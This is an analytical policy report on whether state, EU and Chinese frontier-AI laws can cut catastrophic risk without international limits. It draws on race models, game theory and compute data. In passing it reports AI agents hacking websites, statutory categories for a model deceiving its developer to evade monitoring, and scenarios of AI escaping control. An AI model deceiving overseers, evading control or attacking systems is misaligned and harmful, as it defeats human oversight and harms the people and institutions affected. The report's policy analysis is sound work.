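# Can national AI rules prevent catastrophe without international limits if timelines are short?

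## What do national AI rules require, and how short are short timelines?

Several governments now regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for these companies, and the European Union and China also have binding rules. No international agreement limits how capable AI systems may be.

A company in San Francisco that trains a very large model has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state of California. A company in Hangzhou, China, where DeepSeek is based, can in practice train an equally capable model and report nothing to California. No clause limits the Californian law to local companies, but only the state's attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties, through the courts, and a lawsuit would put little pressure on a firm with no customers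 or assets in the United States. If the Hangzhou model helped someone build a biological weapon, or escaped its developer's control, the harm could still reach California. Can rules that can be enforced only against the first company prevent such a catastrophe while the second keeps building? And how does the answer change if AI that can do most intellectual work is only a few years away?

### Domestic rules, international limits and three tests

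A unilateral domestic rule is a law or binding order that one government adopts without waiting for others to do the same. California's law is an example. The EU's AI Act also counts, because the EU's twenty-seven member countries legislate through common institutions and did not wait for the United States or China. Most of these rules are transparency and reporting rules, which require companies to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but don't restrict what they build. An international limit is a restriction that two or more countries accept together, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

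These terms differ in who has agreed to the rule and how much it demands. One country could impose a hard cap on its own companies, while a treaty could require only reports. The failings of transparency rules therefore don't necessarily apply to everything a single country might do.

"Do the rules work?" can also mean more than one thing. A rule is useful if it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe over some period. It is harmful if it raises that probability, which could happen if it drove development to less careful places. It is sufficient if it brings the probability below the level of risk a society is prepared to accept, even when no other government acts. For example, with invented numbers, a law that cut the probability from 20 percent to 15 would be a major achievement for a single statute, but it would still be far from sufficient if the most a society should tolerate is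 1 percent.

### What the rules contain

Three of the main sets of rules are American state laws. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, cited here in the amended version printed by the New York State Senate (2026). Illinois has SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The main rules also include the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and China's measures on generative AI services.

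| Rule | Whom it binds | Threshold | What developers must disclose | Maximum penalty | Can it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Over 10^26 training operations; "large" means yearly revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incidents within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | No |
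| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a statement of ownership and contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, but a large developer must file its statement before it develops or deploys in the state |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, with a filing duty like New York's |
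| EU AI Act on general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based | 10^23 operations for basic duties; 10^25, or designation by the regulator, for the full set | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and, at the higher tier, risk assessments and serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not as such; the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market |
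| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023 | Providers of such services to the public in mainland China | No compute threshold; filing depends on a service's capacity to influence public opinion | Security assessment and details of the algorithm, to the authorities | Set mostly by other laws on data and cybersecurity | Regulators can suspend a public service; purely internal development is outside the scope |

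SB 53 is the model for the other two American laws. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage, in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below the kind of catastrophe that many people who worry about advanced AI have in mind.

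A large developer must write a framework for these risks, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds at which the company would regard a model as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and the dangers of using the model inside the company. The company chooses the thresholds itself. Once it has published the framework, breaking it is an offence. This is the statute's strongest provision, because it makes a voluntary promise to hold back a dangerous model enforceable. But the company may also change the framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that found its own limit inconvenient could therefore rewrite it and carry on, provided that it gave a justification that was not misleading.

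Developers must publish the main report on a model before or when they deploy it, meaning when they make it available to outsiders. A system that a company keeps to itself, perhaps to speed up its own AI research, triggers no public report. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The public cannot obtain those summaries under the state's records law.

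The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control each count under their own heading only if they lead to death or bodily injury. If a foreign rival copied a frontier model and nobody got hurt, the company would not have to tell the state under the theft heading. Only one category works as an early warning, with a duty to report before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

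Enforcement is modest. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading companies. The European maximum rises with turnover, so at 3 percent, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

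New York weakened its RAISE Act in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. It also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The act is still distinctive in that no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the text sets no safety test that a company could fail, so the rule does not work as a licence, though a later legislature could conceivably turn it into one. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

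Illinois also requires independent audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls unique among the three states. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and a redacted copy of the findings must be posted online within 30 days. The auditor determines whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, so a developer that fully followed a weak framework could pass. The maximum fines, as reported in the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), match New York's.

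Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because the developers release the same models across the country.

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than the American laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the EU's higher tier of duties begins at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and that the European AI Office can also designate smaller models it considers dangerous. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, three models exceeded 10^26 operations and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. Companies seldom disclose their training compute, so the real numbers may well be higher. Providers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report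 serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, including reporting deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, property or the environment. The risks covered include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out.

European regulators also have stronger powers once something goes wrong. If a model poses a systemic risk, the Commission can ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. But these powers only control access to the European market. A company that kept the model in its own data centres outside Europe would lose European customers but could continue training.

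China's Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an algorithm filing, so the state can keep a chatbot away from Chinese users, which California cannot do. But the Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the domestic public, and none of the Measures' requirements depend on how much computing power was used to train a model or whether it could escape control.

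California's SB 1047, an earlier bill by the sponsor of SB 53, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such provision in the newer state bills it compared, and concluded more generally that the strictest proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

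### The federal position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. For most of the past two years, the Trump administration has worked against state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the state's strongest requirements without replacing them with anything comparable.

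The administration gave up some of its resistance in April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted the release of a model called Mythos that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. Its June order created only a voluntary scheme, in which companies may give the government early access. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee both.

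Congress may now take over. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that month's midterm elections Democrats won a margin of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Members of both parties have bills ready, including the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce Department emergency powers over a dangerous model, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) stresses that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats alone have neither the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster nor the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

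### Forecasts beside the legislative calendar

How much delay matters depends on when dangerous systems arrive, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. "Short timelines" here means forecasts that AI able to automate most AI research, or most intellectual work, will arrive within about one to five years.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has one of the shorter timelines. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that "powerful AI", which he defines as systems more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, was perhaps one or two years away. Some readers discount his warnings as hype because he sells the technology. His forecast still matters for policy because he is a prominent advocate of starting with transparency laws.

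In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), arrived at a very different date. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The Institute has also cautioned that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

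Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. The Institute's panel had to date a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to postpone the date. The AI Futures Project, a group known for detailed scenarios of rapid progress, tracks a much narrower milestone that it calls the automated coder, a system that could take over all the programming work of an AI company. That could arrive years before the Institute's criterion is met, and it may be more relevant to catastrophic risk because it could speed up all later AI development. The forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will advance, since Amodei's powerful AI is a demanding standard too, and he expects it some twenty years earlier than the panel expects its own.

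But people have long expected general AI too soon. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as saying that people around him have placed general AI two years away since he began studying it in 2017. The same edition mentions a workshop on automated AI research where experts disagreed about how quickly it would accelerate and noted that existing benchmarks cannot settle the matter. It seems reasonable to treat short timelines as a serious possibility, but not as established. Even a policy that would fail only if AI arrived by 2028 may fail badly enough to worry about.

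These dates can be compared with the time legislation takes. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, 359 days after its introduction. The transparency duties at its core moved even faster. A legislative analysis by the California Legislature attributes their final form to amendments of 5 September 2025, 118 days before they became binding.

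A fairer count would start with SB 1047, which failed in 2024, and come to about two years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces the bill back to that attempt, after which Newsom convened an expert group to work out a different approach. Without the failed bill and the expert report, the 118 days would hardly have been enough.

The EU was slower. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the proposal, and the Commission could enforce them only after 63 months. The starting point is debatable here too, since the original proposal had no chapter on such models and legislators reworked the text after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the duties took almost three years to apply and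 almost four to become enforceable.

Writing in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim uses this kind of delay to argue against Amodei, who wants transparency first, so that evidence can accumulate, and binding requirements afterwards. SB 53, a fairly light law, was adopted almost three years after ChatGPT launched, so Hashim sees no reason to expect a stricter law in under a year. His comparison is a little unfair because it counts years in which nobody had yet proposed a bill. SB 53 itself went from introduction to taking effect in twelve months, and politicians might move faster than that after a frightening incident.

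The statutes' reporting dates support his conclusion better than the argument he gives. If transparency is supposed to supply the evidence for stronger rules, it matters when that evidence comes out. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's first annual report follows a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. If California's summary persuaded legislators at once, and they matched the pace of SB 53, the stronger law would take effect at the very end of 2027, just as Amodei's two years run out. On the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates, the same legislature would have about two decades to make corrections.

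Illinois legislated quickly, but AI capabilities could grow substantially before the first audits under its law. BillTrack50's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) records the introduction of a bill with the same title as SB 315 and similar contents on 3 February 2026, and the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. The first audits can begin in January 2028, about eighteen months after the signing. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. If that trend held, AI systems could complete tasks roughly 16 to 23 times as long when audits began as when the law was signed. A framework written for the capabilities of 2026 would need several thorough revisions in that time, while the law requires a review once a year.

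Governments can also act without new legislation, evidently within weeks if they have existing powers and a strong enough motive. The executive order on early access came about two months after the restricted release of Mythos. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government used its export control powers to block people without US citizenship from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. But the early-access scheme was voluntary, and the June directive restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic could keep developing them.

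## Why might one country's rules fail if others keep racing?

The argument that domestic rules will fail starts from the developers they cannot reach, like the company in Hangzhou. It has five premises:

1. An AI catastrophe that begins in one country can do its damage in others.
2. Developers beyond the home country's reach can build systems capable of causing one.
3. Those developers would carry on much as before if the home country held its own companies back.
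4. Fear of losing to them keeps the home country's rules weak.
5. Nothing will bring them under comparable limits before dangerous systems arrive.

If all five claims are true, domestic rules are not sufficient, though they could still be useful. To show that they do harm, a critic must also show that regulation at home makes the danger abroad worse.

### Harm that crosses borders

There is little reason to doubt that AI built in one country can cause harm in another. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. An engineered pathogen, or a model that copied itself onto foreign servers, could cross borders just as easily and do far more damage.

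An example with invented numbers shows how much a domestic rule can achieve in such a world. Suppose four frontier developers work in the home country, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period, and two work abroad, each with a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the probability that all six avoid catastrophe is 0.95⁴ × 0.90², or about 66 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 34 percent.

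| Situation | Risk from each of 4 home developers | Risk from each of 2 foreign developers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No home rule | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| The rule halves home risks | 2.5% | 10% | 27% |
| The rule halves home risks, but foreign developers grow more reckless | 2.5% | 15% | 35% |
| The rule halves home risks, and foreign developers grow a little safer | 2.5% | 8% | 24% |
| The rule makes home developers perfectly safe | 0% | 10% | 19% |

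Halving the home risks removes about a fifth of the total, which would be an excellent result for one statute. But even eliminating them would leave a risk of 19 percent. The benefit of halving them also disappears if each foreign developer's risk rises to about 14.6 percent, so the statute's effect depends heavily on how rivals react.

The result also depends on the assumption that developers fail independently. They use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could cause several of them to fail. In the extreme case, where every failure at home coincides with a failure abroad and the two foreign developers also fail together, the total risk is only 10 percent, and halving the home risks doesn't change it. But similar methods would also make it easier for foreign developers to adopt a safety technique that a home developer had discovered.

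### How activity leaks away

A rule can also lose part of its effect when risky work continues, grows or moves abroad, which economists call leakage. Relocation is the most obvious route. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 warning by OpenAI's chief executive that the company might leave the EU, and a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Both are statements of intent by people who stood to gain from lighter rules. Frontier developers also depend on enormous data centres, which are much harder to move than a head office.

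Models cross borders more easily than companies do. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and no later law can recall the copies. Weights can also leak, as Abiri describes happening to Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, after which outsiders quickly built a family of models from them. Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the Chinese company DeepSeek later built some smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama.

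A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic documented campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

Sometimes rivals need only know that an idea works. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Finally, rivals can steal from AI companies. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which intruders took a major AI company's proprietary data, and they think American AI companies' security is often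 too weak to keep out skilled state-backed hackers.

Most of this copying would happen with or without a safety rule, so regulation is not to blame for all of it. Cybersecurity duties like those in SB 53 may even reduce theft. But copying makes it more likely that developers abroad can build dangerous systems. Even if a domestic company develops a hazardous capability under careful supervision, a version of it may be running elsewhere without any a few months later.

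### Would rivals keep their speed?

Rivals that copy the leader might also slow down if it does, because they would have less to learn from its products. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without the help they get from following so closely.

Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by learning from American models, and a law made American companies hold new models back for six months of safety testing. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing power to shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing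 power as the one before, so losing a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect, and China is short of chips itself. The article concludes that the United States could perhaps regulate without an agreement with China.

This is a serious challenge to the third premise, though it is mostly about who leads. Delaying releases does not slow what companies build internally, so it does little to stop a model from escaping control before release. Rivals can also steal a model's weights or learn from researchers' gossip before it is released. A slower rival isn't necessarily more careful. If Chinese developers reached a dangerous capability a year later, with the same precautions as before, the American rule would only have delayed the danger by a year. That could be valuable if researchers used the time to make such systems safer, but the delay would not prevent the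 catastrophe by itself.

### How a race erodes caution

Fear of losing the race has already shaped policy in the United States and China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said that America should out-innovate China instead of burdening its developers with European-style rules. Abiri notes that the final version of China's 2023 Interim Measures dropped the blanket licensing in the draft, and he and other scholars connect this change with the race. He admits that the evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial, because Beijing's deliberations are closed.

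*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces caution among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions lower a team's score, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

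Suppose that *n* teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so disaster is as likely as not. Five teams choose 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. More teams make things worse because each one wins less often and so has less to lose by being reckless. Lower enmity helps a lot: if *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

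The size of the lead matters once the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, which makes disaster 90 percent likely.

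Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, with one exception. Extra teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The model has no governments, but a national safety rule is easy to add. Suppose the home team leads by 0.2 at full enmity, and both sides know this. Without a rule, the home team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If a home law requires 0.3, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.1 and has nothing to lose by doing so, which raises the risk to about 90 percent. But if the law requires complete safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk falls to about 20 percent. In this model, a mild rule that slows the leader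 can be worse than no rule, while a very strict one makes disaster much less likely. A government that shared its team's enmity would still reject the strict rule, because its team would lose the race.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one finish line, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real developers release one system after another, and a company in third place could also cause a catastrophe. The model's teams make a single choice and cannot negotiate. Precautions always slow a team down, and a team that can win comfortably uses its advantage to be safer, which a real company might not do. So the model explains why a close race might erode caution, but its percentages are not forecasts.

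### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether a country's rival would also hold back depends on what the rival expects to gain by racing alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for an AI disaster, which helps explain why racing comes out ahead.

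*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. The two tables differ only in the payoff from racing alone. The home country's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

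| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Home country races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trust dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Home country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers for the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman, with one correction. Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back alone, which contradicts their explanation. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma are only illustrative.

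In the prisoner's dilemma, unilateral restraint fails. If the home country holds back, its rival gets 12 points by racing and 10 by holding back, so the rival races and the home country gets 0. In the trust dilemma, the rival gets 10 by matching the restraint and only 2 by racing alone, so it holds back too, provided it believes the restraint is real and will last. If it doesn't believe this and races, the home country again gets 0, one point less than if both had raced. With these payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if the chance that the other will do the same is, in its view, more than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

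Katzke and Futerman argue that a country would gain little by racing alone. They start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals might attack to stop a project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and whoever did control it could dominate their own country.

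Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could believe all this and still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it because that carries the smaller risk. Restraint becomes the better choice only if it brings the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. The usual way to gain that confidence is verification, in which each side checks that the other is keeping its word.

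The trust dilemma's weak point is that governments act on the payoffs they believe in. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ from people's. A government that thinks this way may well see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real dangers are.

According to two formal models, either game can be the right description, depending on the level of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading system gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium among the simple strategies they focus on. At intermediate levels,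 the firms may settle into either racing or mutual restraint. When the danger is high, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern. If players must commit to playing either always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe play is stable while the chance that it wipes out a player's winnings is below about 52 percent. Between 52 and 92 percent, both are stable, and above 92 percent only safe play is. These thresholds come from the game's invented payoffs, but they show how large a danger may have to be before self-interest alone produces caution.

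The models differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer, which matters for transparency rules. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, since a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead in secret before its rival responds. The second result seems more relevant to a long rivalry in which each side can react to the other. But the reports California receives on the internal use of models are confidential, so they would not reassure Beijing. A reporting duty also does not count as holding back in either table, since the companies may keep building.

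The closer a race is, the more both sides risk by racing and the more they would gain from a truce. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a huge head start might want to run, but two runners who are side by side should agree to cancel the race. Close races are dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the teams cannot make such an agreement. Goldstein and Salib accept that a country with a growing lead may have good reason to race harder, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development.

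### One premise, two conclusions

People have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the claim that rivals would keep racing. Some conclude that governments need an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI development. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes verification because the two countries don't trust each other. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

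Others conclude that the home country should not regulate much. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). President Trump rejects a slowdown for the same reason (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

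It is hard to defend both refusals by arguing that rules would bind only one side, because a verified agreement would bind both. Someone who also rejects such an agreement must believe that China would cheat undetected, that the danger is small, or that winning is worth the risk. Trump's position makes the fifth premise more plausible for the next two years. If dangerous systems are two decades away, as the median expert forecasts suggest, one president's refusal is much weaker evidence about whether limits will arrive in time.

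Safety rules might shrink America's lead over China only slightly, according to a rough 2025 estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He assumed that a leading company would spend about $25 million a year on the evaluations that laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. He expected a next-generation model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the evaluations would add a tenth of a percent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates wanted next. If the United States could otherwise train models ten times as large as China's, the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

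Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of progress. On that scale, a 2 percent cost equals three to six days of progress. Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more, because it could shrink the American advantage to about twofold, according to an estimate he cites. He points out that some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including Sacks, have supported looser limits on chip exports.

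His reply answers the claim that the present state laws will lose the race well. But those laws cost little because they require little, and a rule strong enough to prevent a catastrophe would probably cause delays as well as expense. A six-month delay would use up between a quarter and half of a lead of one to two years, and most or all of the six to nine months that Sacks claims. The loss might matter less if rivals slowed down too, as ChinaTalk says they would. The 1 percent figure also rests on informal conversations. Alexander accepts that much stronger rules could matter, particularly once China has enough chips of its own.

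Abiri criticizes the case for deregulation more broadly. He says it depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country more secure despite the risks of haste. He disputes the lasting lead by citing a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He also disputes the security benefit, arguing that a country that rushes to win creates dangerous systems that its adversaries soon copy, and risks losing control of the most powerful ones.

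His evidence that rules need not slow development is less convincing. Much of it comes from finance, environmental policy and medicine. He notes that the median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms. This shows that well-funded regulators work faster than poorly funded ones, but AI developers in most of the United States currently don't have to wait for any approval. One of his AI examples suggests that rules do slow development. To show that China regulates too, he mentions that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. That is a considerable delay, even if Chinese regulators later cleared most leading models within weeks.

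His claim that leads don't last also counts against relying on domestic rules. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by sacrificing safety for speed, but developers outside the reach of its laws will also soon match its own careful companies.

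## How much frontier development do a few countries' rules cover?

Few companies build the most capable AI, and most of them are American, so rules in one or two countries might cover most of the risk without a treaty. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the US government has little interest in an international agreement because many of the largest AI companies are based in the United States, where it can regulate them if it chooses.

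How much the rules cover depends on what one counts. The obvious candidates are record-setting models, computing power, and developers above the legal thresholds.

### Who builds the best models

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its 2026 data insight on GPT-4's unusually long lead covers every model that set a record on its release. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks, and all of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These three companies have their headquarters in California, so by this measure a single state's rules could cover the whole frontier.

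But a list of record holders leaves out the developers just behind them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its score of 150.0 was a record. By June 2026, at least six other companies had a model that scored higher: Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. DeepSeek fell short by 0.3 points. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so some of these companies may not have passed GPT-5, and DeepSeek may have. Still, the American share of developers at this level fell from all of them to roughly four in seven in less than a year.

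The index also depends on published test results, so it can miss a stronger system that a company keeps to itself.

### Where the computing power is

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run these models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate of where the chips are, dated 27 October 2026. It estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

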